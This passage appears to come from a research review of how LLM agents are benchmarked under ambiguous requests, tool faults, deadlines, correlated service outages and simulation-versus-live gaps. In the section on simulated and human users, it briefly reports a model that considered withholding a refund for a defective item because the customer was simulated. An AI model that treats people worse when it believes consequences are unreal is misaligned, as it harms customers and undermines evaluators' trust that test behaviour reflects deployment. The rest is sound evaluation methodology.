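*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied problems with both requests and tools, using τ²-bench and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. A language model made the user's instructions ambiguous, contradictory or full of irrelevant details. It also changed tool results into errors, incomplete answers or misleading ones. The team tuned this model's prompt to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

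Both benchmarks allow the two kinds of noise in the same run, but the main results report them separately. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. With both, it would solve 52% if the losses add up, or 61% if the tasks lost to user noise are all among those lost to tool noise. The published scores cannot show whether the true figure falls within that range, or where.

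The combined effect of ambiguity and tool failure is worth measuring because ambiguity that is harmless when the tools work may be serious when they don't. Ambiguous instructions alone did only limited harm, which Wang and colleagues explain by the models' ability to guess what a user means from general knowledge. Tool noise did more harm, because tool results are the agent's only evidence about the state of the applications. An agent cannot work out from general knowledge which of two Thursday reviews has moved, so it needs reliable tool results to resolve that kind of ambiguity.

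Later work has used the benchmark to evaluate training methods. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models in simulated environments, adding user or tool noise to some of the practice runs. The larger model scored 43.2% on retail tasks with noise, compared with 37.7% after similar training without noise. They report one score under noise for each domain and do not specify whether a run could contain both kinds. They acknowledge that noise in real environments can be "compositional".

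Their data also suggest that noise could make deadlines harder to meet. Before this training, the smaller model made 7.1 tool calls per retail task under normal conditions and 13.9 with noise. These tasks had no deadline, but an agent that needs nearly twice as many calls may miss one even if it gets everything right.

A limit on steps can have the same effect. In *StressWeb*, agents could take at most 100 steps, and each of the six perturbations ran separately on the same 149 tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps on unaltered websites, 78 with pop-ups, and 96 when some buttons needed a double click with no indication of this. If the extra steps from each problem were added together, a task on a website with both would take about 107 steps, more than the limit. The true number could be higher, because the limit also cut off some of the runs behind these averages.

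*ToolRobustBench* pairs vague requests with unstable tools, so it covers two of the three demands in one run. AppWorld-UL combines up to three problems in a task, but they all concern the request or the user's approval. None of these tests crosses ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines on the same tasks.

### Gaia2's case against combined tasks

Gaia2 has tasks for each of the three demands. Its developers, Froger and colleagues, tried writing tasks that combined three or more abilities, but found them unnatural and the results hard to interpret. They wanted each failure to point to a particular weakness. They also argue that realistic tasks already combine abilities, since a task with a deadline often involves searching and several write actions.

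Their objection is reasonable for tasks that someone writes from scratch, because a writer who must fit an ambiguity, an outage and a deadline into one story may well produce a puzzle instead of an ordinary request. But only the ambiguity has to be part of the story. A tester can add a deadline in a few words and inject a fault without changing the request.

Gaia2's own Noise tasks work this way. Froger and colleagues added disturbances to existing tasks and did not need to write new solutions, because the verifier checks only the agent's write actions.

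Some of these tasks may already combine tool failures with ambiguous requests or deadlines. They come from Gaia2-mini, a 160-task subset, but Froger and colleagues do not specify how many of its tasks test each ability. The subset appears to include the two harder groups, Ambiguity and Time. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2% of it without noise. On the full benchmark, the model averaged 37.6% across all five abilities and 51.9% across the other three. A subset without Ambiguity and Time tasks would have to be unusually difficult to produce such a low score.

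If the subset is evenly divided, it contains 32 Ambiguity tasks and 32 Time tasks. Separate scores for each group, with and without noise, would show how much noise hurts performance when a request is ambiguous or time is short, but the published noise results do not separate the groups. The Time scores would also be hard to use, because Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 8.1% of the full set of Time tasks even without noise, which leaves little room for a drop.

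To measure an interaction, testers would also need the same tasks without the ambiguity or the deadline. The instant mode partly provides this for deadlines, since it removes the time the model spends generating responses. Testers could run every Time task in four versions by switching the noise and the instant mode on and off, without writing anything new. For ambiguity, they would have to write a clear version of each request.

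Comparing versions of a task also makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent repeatedly solves a task with any two of the demands but fails with all three, the combination is the likely cause. The record of its actions may then show where it went wrong.

Part of the objection still stands, because some combinations have no clear right answer. If a user takes 15 minutes to reply and the deadline is in 10, the agent has to guess or be late, and the tester has to decide which is better. Two perturbations that each leave a task solvable can also make it impossible together. In AgentPerturb's acquisition task, the figure missing from the notes was still in a slide deck. If the tool for opening slides had also failed, the agent could have found the figure only by asking.

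Testers can catch such cases by scripting a solution for each task and checking that it passes in every condition. In the running example, a script that repairs the booking while it waits for the user's answer finishes in 9 of the 10 minutes.

### Eight conditions on the same tasks

A factorial design runs every combination of the factors on the same tasks. Three demands, each present or absent, give eight conditions.

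In the running example, the clear request would name the team whose review has moved, and the ambiguous one would leave the name out. In both versions, the calendar would contain two reviews, and the correct messages and booking would be the same. The room reservation would either work or time out, and the task would have either a noon deadline or none.

In every condition, the fault should occur at the same point in the task, such as the first attempt to reserve a room, because Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a run usually did more harm than noise at the beginning or end. Testers should also count runs in which the agent never reached the fault. Leaving them out would make the conditions less comparable, because an agent that is waiting for an answer may never try to book a room. Running the conditions in random order prevents a slow day at the model's provider from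 affecting only one of them.

Let *p*₀ be the success rate with neither an ambiguous request nor a tool failure, *p*_A the rate with only the ambiguity, *p*_T the rate with only the tool failure, and *p*_AT the rate with both. The interaction on the additive scale is

*I* = (*p*_AT − *p*_A) − (*p*_T − *p*₀).

This is the effect of a tool failure when the request is ambiguous, minus its effect when the request is clear. A negative value means the two demands together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The observed-to-expected ratio uses the same four rates but combines the separate effects by multiplying them instead of adding them.

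To find the three-way interaction, testers calculate *I* without a deadline and with one, then subtract the first value from the second. In the running example, *I* is zero without a deadline, because the agent always succeeds. With the deadline, *I* is −100 points, because the agent fails only when it faces both other demands. The three-way interaction is therefore −100 points.

A deadline can lower success because correct actions come too late or because the agent behaves differently when it knows about the deadline. The runs without a deadline help separate these causes if the software records when each write took effect. Suppose 60% of those runs finished correctly within ten minutes. If agents that know about a ten-minute deadline succeed 70% of the time, they have used the information well, but if they succeed only 50% of the time, the pressure has probably made their decisions worse.

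The length of the deadline can change the result completely. In the running example, the agent needs 4 minutes with no other demand, 9 with an ambiguous request, 8 with a tool failure and 13 with both.

| Deadline (minutes) | Neither | Ambiguous request | Tool failure | Both | *I* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | fail | −100 |
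| 8.5 | pass | fail | pass | fail | 0 |
| 6 | pass | fail | fail | fail | +100 |

With a six-minute deadline, either problem alone makes the agent fail, and the interaction is positive only because success cannot fall below zero. A tester who used only this deadline might conclude that the two problems partly cancel each other out. It is therefore better to try several deadlines, including one that leaves enough time for each problem alone but not for both in sequence.

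### How many runs are enough

An interaction takes more runs to measure than the effect of a single demand. If every condition has a success rate *p* and *n* independent runs, the standard error of *I* is

√(4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 80% success and 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the interaction has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The average effect of a tool failure has a standard error of 4 points, because it compares one half of the 400 runs with the other half. The interaction is the difference between two tool-failure effects, each estimated from only half of the runs.

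A standard error of 8 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 16 points. If the true interaction were 16 points, the test would detect it only about half the time. Halving the standard error takes 400 runs per condition. A tester would need 16 times as many runs to detect an interaction half the size of a tool failure's average effect as reliably as the average effect itself.

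With all eight conditions, testers can average *I* over the runs with and without a deadline, which reduces its standard error to 5.7 points. But averaging would hide an interaction that appears only with a deadline. The estimate of the three-way interaction has a standard error of 11.3 points, so 100 runs per condition are enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

How the runs are divided between tasks also matters. A hundred runs could be 20 tasks with five runs each, or 100 tasks with one run each. Repeated runs help identify tasks an agent reliably solves or fails, but they provide less information about other tasks. Suppose the true interaction varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error of the average is then about 12 points with 20 tasks and about 9 with 100 tasks.

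Testers can account for this variation by calculating the interaction separately for each task. If *s* is the standard deviation of those values and *m* is the number of tasks, the standard error of their average is *s*/√*m*. Treating five runs of one task as five independent tasks makes the result look more certain than it is. Using the same tasks in every condition keeps a task that is always hard from distorting the comparison, because it lowers all four success rates.

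It also helps to decide in advance which interactions to test. Three demands have three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Testing all four on ten models gives 40 results. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if no interactions existed.

### Testing pairs without testing everything

Eight conditions are manageable, but real problems come in more than two versions. A tool can fail with or without an error message, briefly or permanently, and in any of several applications. The user may reply after one minute or ten. Ten such factors with two settings each would produce 1,024 combinations.

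A pairwise covering set is a much smaller selection of conditions that includes, for any two factors, every combination of their settings at least once. Six well-chosen conditions are enough for ten factors with two settings each, because every condition covers many pairs of settings at once.

AgentPerturb has four sources of information, each of which can stay as it is or change in one of three ways. Testing all 256 combinations on 25 tasks would take 6,400 runs per model. But 16 conditions can cover every pair of changes to different sources, which would take 400 runs, only 100 more than Xu and colleagues used to test the changes one at a time.

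The saving comes at a cost, which the three demands in the running example make clear. These four conditions form a pairwise covering set:

- no demands
- an ambiguous request and a tool failure
- an ambiguous request and a deadline
- a tool failure and a deadline

The agent in the running example passes all four, so the test would miss its failure. Another covering set consists of each demand alone and all three together. The agent would fail the last condition, but the tester could not tell whether two of the demands would have been enough to cause the failure. The averages would also be misleading, because each demand would seem to lower success by 50 points although none lowers it alone.

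Research on ordinary software gives some idea of how often pairs of conditions are enough. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed failure reports from several kinds of software to find how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. One or two conditions were enough for 97% of the failures in medical devices, but for only 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. With up to three conditions, the figures for the browser and the server rose to 95% and 89%, and no failure needed more than six.

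These percentages may not apply to LLM agents. A software bug usually produces the same failure under the same conditions, so one run per condition may be enough to find it. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will fail some runs in any condition, so testers still need to repeat each one. Kuhn and colleagues also limited their argument to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. An agent's behaviour can depend on whether a tool fails before or after the agent asks the user a question.

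A covering set can still help testers choose the details within each demand, such as the type of fault, the application it affects and the time the user takes to reply. Testers could run all eight combinations of ambiguous requests, tool failures and deadlines, and use the covering set to vary these details. That would guarantee that the three-way combination is included without testing every version of it.

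## Dependencies between applications that simulated environments leave out

One fault can disable the chat, the calendar and the booking service together, and a successful action in one application can change what another contains. A covering set treats the application that fails as one more detail to vary, as if the chat application could break without affecting the others. If a simulation leaves out these links between applications, an agent may pass by behaving in ways that would fail in live services.

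### How applications depend on one another

Applications can share records. In the running example, the chat application might copy its team lists from the contacts application. If the contacts application has lost three of the team's eight members, the chat application's list will lack them too. An agent that compares the two lists as a precaution will find that they agree.

An action in one application can also have effects in another. Moving a meeting in a live calendar may send an e-mail to everyone invited, and a single argument of the tool call can determine whether it does. A copy of Google's calendar documentation in the code of the Chromium browser project lists an optional argument, sendUpdates, for deleting an event. Agno's *Calendar Event Creator*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, explains that the toolkit's calendar tool e-mails attendees only on request. An agent that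 moves a meeting and then writes to the team may therefore inform everyone once or twice, depending on a setting the user never mentioned.

Two applications that hold copies of the same record may update them at different times. A booking service could show a new reservation at 11:53 while the calendar still lists the room as free at 11:58. An agent that checks the calendar would conclude that the booking failed and might reserve a second room.

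One login often opens several applications. If the login service stops issuing credentials, the agent will lose access to the chat, calendar and booking services, even though each of them still works. Permissions can have the same effect. An administrator who withdraws the agent's access to the calendar can also cut off its access to room bookings.

Rate limits may apply to a whole account instead of a single tool. An agent that runs two hundred searches to find out which review has moved could then be unable to send the message. Other agents in the same company may also use up the limit.

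A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several applications at once. The fault can be in anything the applications share, such as a login service, a database, a network or the power supply of a data centre.

Actions that involve several services usually can't be undone as a whole. A single database can group changes into a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do, but a chat application and a booking service from different companies rarely offer that. A similar problem can arise within a single shop. Chen and colleagues describe a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. If the agent returns the shirt before finding that the larger size is out of stock, the user loses a shirt they might have preferred to keep, so the agent should check the stock first.

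Finally, other people and agents act while the agent is working. A colleague may reserve a room after the agent has listed it as free but before the agent books it. If the colleague also uses an agent, this may happen even when only a second or two passes between the two steps.

### What spreads between applications in Gaia2

Froger and colleagues describe how Gaia2's applications are connected and mention some links that they left out. They generated each fictional phone's contacts first. The generator then used these contacts to write e-mails, so every correspondent has an entry. It also checked the people in calendar events against the contacts and matched past cab rides to the area where the user lives. The shopping application and the file system were independent of the rest.

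The paper also lists three kinds of consistency that the generator does not enforce. The time of a message may conflict with the calendar, two people may be close in one application and distant in another, and a message may mention a photo that is not in the file system. Conflicts between messages and the calendar could affect a task like the running example, where the agent compares the chat history with the calendar. The agent can't tell whether such a conflict is a clue or an error in the generated data.

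All this happens before a run starts. During the run, each application stores its own data, and its tools operate on that data. According to Froger and colleagues, changes that the agent doesn't make come from events that the task's writer planned.

In one example, the user wants the family's streaming password. The agent asks the user's mother for it in the chat application, and she answers by e-mail. The agent has to notice the reply in a different application, which is a realistic test of working across services. But the e-mail is a planned event, not a result of what the agent wrote. In most runs, the software starts the second half of a task only if the verifier has accepted the first half. On the test set, where the software cannot see the correct answers, the second half starts as soon as the agent reports to the user. The mother's e-mail could then arrive even if the agent never asked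 her for the password, although the agent should still fail the task because its message is missing.

Planned events can also make a guest add or delete a meeting, but Froger and colleagues do not describe the calendar sending any automatic e-mails when the agent creates or moves a meeting. In a demonstration by Hugging Face, the agent texts four relatives about a birthday party and then creates a calendar event with all four as guests. In a live calendar with notifications on, each relative would have received both the text and a calendar invitation.

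In Gaia2's Agent2Agent tasks, each application has an agent that works only when the main agent calls on it, and then reports back. These agents do not compete with the main agent, so none of them would take a room that it was about to book.

Gaia2's verifier fails an agent that makes a mistake even if the agent corrects it, so cleaning up unfinished work earns no credit. If an agent reserves a room and then finds that it can't reach the team, it fails whether it cancels the reservation or leaves it in place.

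ARE, the software behind Gaia2, could represent more of these links. A tester can add conditional events, which occur only when something else has happened, so moving a meeting could trigger an invitation. Developers can also connect a database, which could let two applications read the same records. However, Froger and colleagues chose to keep each application's data separate partly because this makes experiments easy to repeat under the same conditions.

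### What other environments include

Less is certain about the other leading environments. Froger and colleagues describe AppWorld, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench as environments that change only when the agent acts. In such an environment, no colleague can take the last free room. The description is too strong for τ²-bench because its simulated user can also operate tools, hence the term "dual-control environment" in its subtitle. ToolSandbox tests tool use in conversations, and its scoring can include "minefields", events that must not happen during a run.

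The table compares these environments with Toolathlon and ReliabilityBench. "Not described" means that the environment's own paper describes no such mechanism. "Not checked" means that the answer would have to come from the environment's own paper or code, so it is not evidence that the dependency is missing.

| Dependency | Gaia2 | ReliabilityBench | AppWorld and ToolSandbox | τ²-bench | Toolathlon |
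|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared records | consistent at the start, separate during the run | within each domain | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Effects that spread | through planned events | not described | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Delayed synchronisation | not described | random stale data | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Shared logins and permissions | separate tools for agent and user, no logins described | no logins | not checked | not checked | not checked |
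| Shared rate limits | not described | random limits on single calls | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Common-cause failure | not described | named, but not run | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| No undo across services | repairs count as failures | not described | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Others acting meanwhile | through planned events | not described | none | simulated user | not checked |

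Gupta acknowledges that ReliabilityBench lacks outside services, logins and data that change in real time. Its rate limits also differ from real ones because a call hits the limit at random, however many calls came before it, so an agent gains nothing by making fewer calls or spacing them out.

### Why independent random faults mislead

The simplest way to imitate an unreliable service is to make each call fail with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, three attempts at the same call will all fail only one time in a thousand (0.1³), so an agent that keeps retrying will nearly always succeed.

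Now suppose the booking service is also unavailable 10% of the time, but in outages that each last an hour. An agent that starts during an outage and has eight minutes for retries succeeds only if the outage ends within those eight minutes, which has a probability of 8/60, or about 13%. The agent fails in about 8.7% of all runs, nearly 90 times as often as with independent faults, although the service is available for the same share of the time. In those failed runs, it also spends eight minutes on retries when it could have told the user about the problem.

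Average failure rates for single services also don't show how often several fail together. Three services that are each unavailable 10% of the time are all unavailable at once 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if every failure comes from a shared login.

Most cases are somewhere in between. Let *c* be the probability that the login is down and *r* the probability that a service fails for reasons of its own. Each service is then unavailable with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*, and all three are unavailable with probability

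*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³.

The table keeps each service unavailable 10% of the time and varies how much of that the login accounts for.

| Share of each service's downtime due to the login | All three unavailable (%) | At least one unavailable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| One tenth | 1.1 | 25.6 |
| Half | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| All | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Even if the shared login causes only a tenth of the downtime, all three services fail together about eleven times as often as they would with independent faults, while the chance that at least one service is down is lower. A simulation with independent faults therefore overstates the difficulty of tasks that need all three services and understates the difficulty of plans that use one service as a backup for another.

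### Random faults in two benchmarks

In one experiment in *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the software rejected each tool call independently, with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%. The agents had to fill gaps in a grid, such as a course timetable, using tools that look up courses and check whether the timetable obeys the rules. The paper reports results for one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the timetable tasks. Its scores fell at 10% and further at 30%.

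They conclude that larger and harder grids were worst affected. But the timetable domain has only 54 tasks, one for each combination of size and difficulty, so comparing two combinations means comparing only two tasks.

In this experiment, repeating a rejected call is nearly always a good choice. The model took 156 steps per task on average in the main tests, and the limit was 600. With 30% of calls rejected, repeating each one until it succeeded would raise the average to about 223, so a lack of steps is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The model may have reacted badly to the rejections, or the rejections may have counted towards a separate limit on queries. In either case, the experiment doesn't show how the model would cope with a service that stays down.

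The tools in AgentCE-Bench read their answers from fixed files, so nothing changes while the agent waits. Yang and colleagues chose this design for speed. They calculate that interaction with the environment takes about 41% of evaluation time in τ²-bench and 34% in WebArena, which simulates websites.

ReliabilityBench also draws a new random number for every call. Gupta labels some faults as ones that a retry can't fix, such as a changed data format. But in the published algorithm, the label only determines whether the agent receives an error message or altered data. At the medium fault level, the next call has an 82.5% chance of working normally, whatever happened to the last one.

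The heaviest fault setting in ReliabilityBench includes a "cascading failure", a name that suggests one failure causing others. It would have made up a fifth of the faults in that setting and affected 5.5% of all calls. However, Gupta does not explain what it does, and ran only the fault-free and medium settings.

Froger and colleagues mention temporary outages as a reason for including noise in Gaia2, but they do not describe a fault that lasts for a set time or affects several applications. ToolMaze's permanent faults are closer to an outage, but they disable only one of a set of interchangeable tools. An outage in a shared login service might disable the backup tool as well.

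### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and other services to companies, so many companies' applications depend on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces an outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, to one empty address record in its Northern Virginia region. The record was for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

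The record became empty because two copies of the same program interfered with each other. Each copy checked once that its list of addresses was newer than the current one, and then began to install it. One copy was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which removed all the addresses. Engineers had to repair the record by hand because the software could not. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it checks that a room is free, works on something else and then books the room without checking again.

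Other services failed within minutes. The table shows some of them, with times in the Pacific time zone.

| Service | What went wrong | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | programs could not open new connections | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| AWS console | many customers could not sign in | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am |
| Security Token Service | errors and delays in issuing credentials | 11:51 pm to 1:19 am, 8:31 to 9:59 am |
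| Support console | customers could not create or view support cases | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Amazon Connect, for call centres | calls and chats failed, some staff could not sign in | 11:56 pm to 1:20 pm, with a partial recovery |
| New virtual servers | launches failed or had connection problems | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |

DynamoDB was down for almost three hours, so an agent with a ten-minute deadline would have gained nothing by retrying its calls. The Security Token Service recovered at 1:19 am but had new problems from 8:31 am, because automatic checks in another part of the network were reporting healthy servers as faulty.

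Some error messages pointed to the wrong cause. To help the system recover, engineers limited the number of requests it would accept, and many customers who tried to launch a server received the message "request limit exceeded". AWS began to relax this emergency limit at 11:23 am and had removed it by 1:50 pm. An agent that received the message would normally conclude that it had sent too many requests itself and should wait a few seconds.

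Retries also delayed the recovery. The software that manages AWS's servers had to renew its connection to each one, but there were so many servers that the attempts expired before they could finish. New attempts joined a growing queue until the software stopped making progress. Thousands of agents retrying at once could overload a recovering service in a similar way. A simulation with a fixed failure rate cannot reproduce this, because retries there don't make the service worse.

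One failure affected customers of Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, all over the world. They could not run queries with one common type of account, because Redshift relied on Northern Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. Accounts stored in Redshift itself still worked, so switching to one would have helped, but moving to another region would not. An agent could hardly have known this from the error messages.

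Redshift also shows how much harm a half-finished action can do. When its servers' credentials expired, the software began to replace the servers but could not launch new ones, so the affected systems could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 am on October 21, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

The AWS support console switched successfully to a backup in another region, but a system that holds account information then returned invalid data, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the console to bypass that system if it returned errors, but not if it returned wrong data. Customers therefore could not report problems through the usual channel. An agent may likewise be unable to tell the user about an outage if the chat it would use is also down.

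Virtual servers that were already running continued to work during the outage. Customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use them, although updates between those copies and Northern Virginia were delayed. The summary covers only AWS's own services, so it does not show which calendars or chat applications were unavailable.

### Outages in 2026

AWS's public list of major incidents had no entry for 2026 as of July 12, but Microsoft had at least two relevant outages that year. Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026), a university status page, reproduces Microsoft's notice about a disruption in April. According to the preliminary findings, a configuration change by an outside network provider cut off access to several Microsoft 365 services until Microsoft rerouted the traffic. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* quotes Microsoft's review of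 a separate incident in January, when a power interruption in one part of a Washington State region affected many database, storage and messaging services.

A third case, if confirmed, would be even closer to the running example. Messageware, a software vendor, reports that a fault in Microsoft's authentication settings on August 31, 2026 affected Outlook first, then Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the cause, and confirming it would require Microsoft's own review.

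### When an omission matters

A dependency missing from a simulation matters only if it changes which agent behaviour succeeds. For example, one agent might try to send an urgent message through the chat application three times in quick succession, while another tries once and then switches to e-mail. The table shows how often each approach fails to send the message when each application is unavailable 10% of the time.

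| How failures occur | Chat three times (%) | Chat, then e-mail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each call fails independently | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hour-long outages, independent for each application | about 10 | 1 |
| Hour-long outages of a shared login | about 10 | about 10 |

Repeating the call looks ten times as reliable as switching to e-mail when faults are independent, but it is ten times less reliable when the applications have separate outages. A tester who simulated only independent faults would then recommend the wrong behaviour. If both applications share a login, the agent that repeats the call and the one that switches do equally badly, so the same simulation would overrate both and suggest a difference between them that doesn't exist.

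An outage rate of 10% is much too high for a major provider. The AWS disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and one such event a year would affect a service 0.17% of the time. AWS's list of disruptions has 18 entries for all its regions since April 2011. But rare outages can cause most of the failures that remain after retries. If each call fails independently 1% of the time, three attempts all fail in one run out of a million, whereas one long outage a year would affect about one run in 600.

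Whether an omission matters depends on the task. In the running example, the user does not ask the agent to edit the calendar, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated calendar sends invitations. It would matter if the user wrote, "Move Thursday's review to 3 pm and make sure the team knows." The agent would then have to send a separate message in a simulation without invitations, but that message might be redundant in a live calendar with notifications on, where moving the meeting could be enough.

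Shared rate limits could also affect comparisons between agents. Froger and colleagues found that models that made more tool calls tended to score higher on Gaia2, where reading data carries no penalty except the time it takes. If the whole account had a tight limit, the same thorough search could use it up and prevent the agent from sending its message. Omitting the limit from a simulation would be harmless if no agent came close to reaching it.

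Testers can find out whether a dependency matters without rebuilding the whole simulation. To imitate a login outage, the simulator could determine once per run whether the login fails and, if it does, reject every call to the applications that depend on it for a set period. Testers would also run the same tasks with independent faults, keeping each application's average availability the same. If the same agents and strategies perform best in both versions, the version with independent faults is good enough for choosing between them, though it may still overstate how often they succeed.

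## Whether results from simulated environments hold in live services

Adding shared logins and hour-long outages makes a simulation more realistic, but only a comparison with live use can establish whether its results carry over. How closely the simulated and live results need to match depends on whether a tester is claiming that one agent is better than another, that an agent will reach a certain success rate in live use, or that an agent can fail in a particular way.

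### What each claim needs

A simulation can rank agents correctly even when its scores are far from the live ones. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time in live use and agent B 60%. A simulation that adds 14 points to both scores keeps A ahead, but one that adds 5 points to A and 20 to B puts B ahead, 80% to 75%. The ranking holds as long as any advantage the simulation gives B is smaller than the real gap of 10 points. Simulating faults as independent random events can reverse a ranking, because it favours an agent that keeps retrying over one that switches to e-mail.

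Predicting a success rate is much harder. The tasks, users and faults must occur in the same proportions as in live use, and the verifier must count the same outcomes as success. If an agent solves 95% of clear requests and 50% of ambiguous ones, it scores 72.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If only one request in ten is ambiguous in live use, the rate would be 90.5%. A factorial design helps because testers can reweight its results for each condition once they know the real proportions.

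One run may be enough to show that a failure can happen, provided that the situation behind it can also arise in a live service. For example, any service that can carry out a request after reporting a timeout could lead an agent to create duplicates, as happened in Li's simulated services. But a simulation without failures doesn't show that they won't happen in a live service, because it may lack the situation that causes them.

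For simulated results to hold in live services, the agent must also behave in the simulation as it would if the consequences were real. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a conference talk about simulated and live businesses, describes a run in which Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. It is unclear whether the model would treat a real customer that way.

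### The case for simulation

A tester can reset a simulated calendar to 11:50 and run the same task a hundred times, with the same two reviews and the same timeout. In a live service, the first attempt changes the calendar, and colleagues who have read one message will react differently to the next. Without resets, testers could not run all eight combinations of ambiguity, tool failure and deadline on the same task.

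In a simulation, the tester also knows the right answer, because they decided which review moved. In a live mailbox, someone would have to ask the user what they meant, and the user might not remember. Mistakes in a simulation also do no harm, as with the duplicate charges in Li's simulated billing service, which nobody had to pay.

Rare faults are another strong reason to simulate. A team that wants to see how its agent behaves in a major outage might wait a year for one, and then have only that event to study. A simulator can produce a hundred outages of different lengths in an afternoon.

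Live results can be unrepresentative too, since a trial covers particular users in a particular month. A simulation whose assumptions are written down may be easier to correct than a live trial in which nobody recorded what else changed.

### Faults taken from bug reports

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, present their benchmark as a study of the sim-to-real gap. Its 199 tasks are single-turn, so the agent receives one request and has to produce the right tool call, without a longer conversation. The 22 perturbations fall into four groups:

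- typos and rewordings in the request or the tool descriptions
- extra tools that resemble the right one or share its name
- misleading tool names and misleading information about cost or speed
- runtime errors, such as timeouts, rate limits and rejected logins

Zhou and colleagues linked every type to a bug report for a widely used agent framework or to a peer-reviewed study. In one bug report, OpenAI's software for building agents froze because two servers offered tools with the same name.

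The tests covered 21 models, most of them with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Extra tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were more accurate without perturbations, but their accuracy did not consistently fall less when errors occurred. The table gives the accuracy of five models, with the last column calculated from the published drops in accuracy. The two ToolRL models are versions of the same small model, trained differently.

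| Model | No perturbation (%) | All perturbations (%) | Runtime errors only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 52.7 | 46.5 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| ToolRL 3B, ordinary training | 63.8 | 40.4 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL 3B, perturbed training | 64.3 | 46.3 | 41.2 |

LoopTool-32B beats MUA-RL-32B by about 10 points without perturbations but trails it by about 8 when a runtime error occurs. The exact margin is uncertain because all six types of error were tested on the same 199 tasks. Still, a ranking from a simulation without faults may not hold even in a simulation with faults.

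The bug reports are good evidence that such faults occur, but they do not show how often. In the runtime tests, the software always replaces the result of the first tool call with an error, so the scores cannot predict the success rate in actual use. The benchmark also includes no live services, so the "gap" that Zhou and colleagues measure is between two kinds of simulated test.

Other work uses similar language for simulated results. *AndroidReality* (2026) adds perturbations to an existing benchmark that runs on an Android emulator. Froger and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the sim-to-real gap "is real" and note that the best model solved only 42% of Gaia2. A low score on a harder simulation is evidence of a gap only if someone also tests the agent in live applications.

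### Training on randomised faults

Robotics engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training a controller in many simulations with different friction, lighting and weights, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training. Zhou and colleagues applied this method to tool use by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 3,900 perturbed examples. They included the first three groups of perturbations but left out runtime errors.

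The model given the new training nevertheless coped better with runtime errors. These errors lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the same model after ordinary training, so the new training reduced the loss by about 27%. Out of 1,194 runs with a runtime error, failures fell from 808 to 702.

Most of the improvement came from the model giving up less often. Runs with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while runs with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to retry more persistently.

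The scoring rewards persistence by giving a model full credit if it calls the correct tool after the error and none if it suggests trying again later. That is reasonable when a search times out once, but not during a long login outage or when a room reservation may already have gone through. The training therefore transferred to new faults for which retrying happened to be right, but the same habit could do harm with others.

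A second experiment better measures how much of the benefit is lost on perturbations absent from training. Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on rewordings and extra tools, then tested it on misleading names and descriptions. Accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. When a training set of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training without these thus produced a little over a third of the gain achieved by including them.

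Testing on randomised faults has the same limitation. A good average over many random errors is evidence only about errors of those kinds. To check whether the result extends to other kinds, testers can choose an agent using some families of faults and then test it on a family they held back. But even a wide range of independent faults will not include an outage that affects several services at once.

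### Simulated and human users

Luo and colleagues cite Bean and colleagues' randomised trial of medical advice, in which language models were 94.9% accurate by themselves, but accuracy was 34.5% when human participants worked with them. The trial did not involve agents that act across applications, and the comparison measures the accuracy lost in conversation between a person and a model, not the error introduced by simulating a patient. It does show that a model can have the necessary knowledge and still fail to help the person who needs it.

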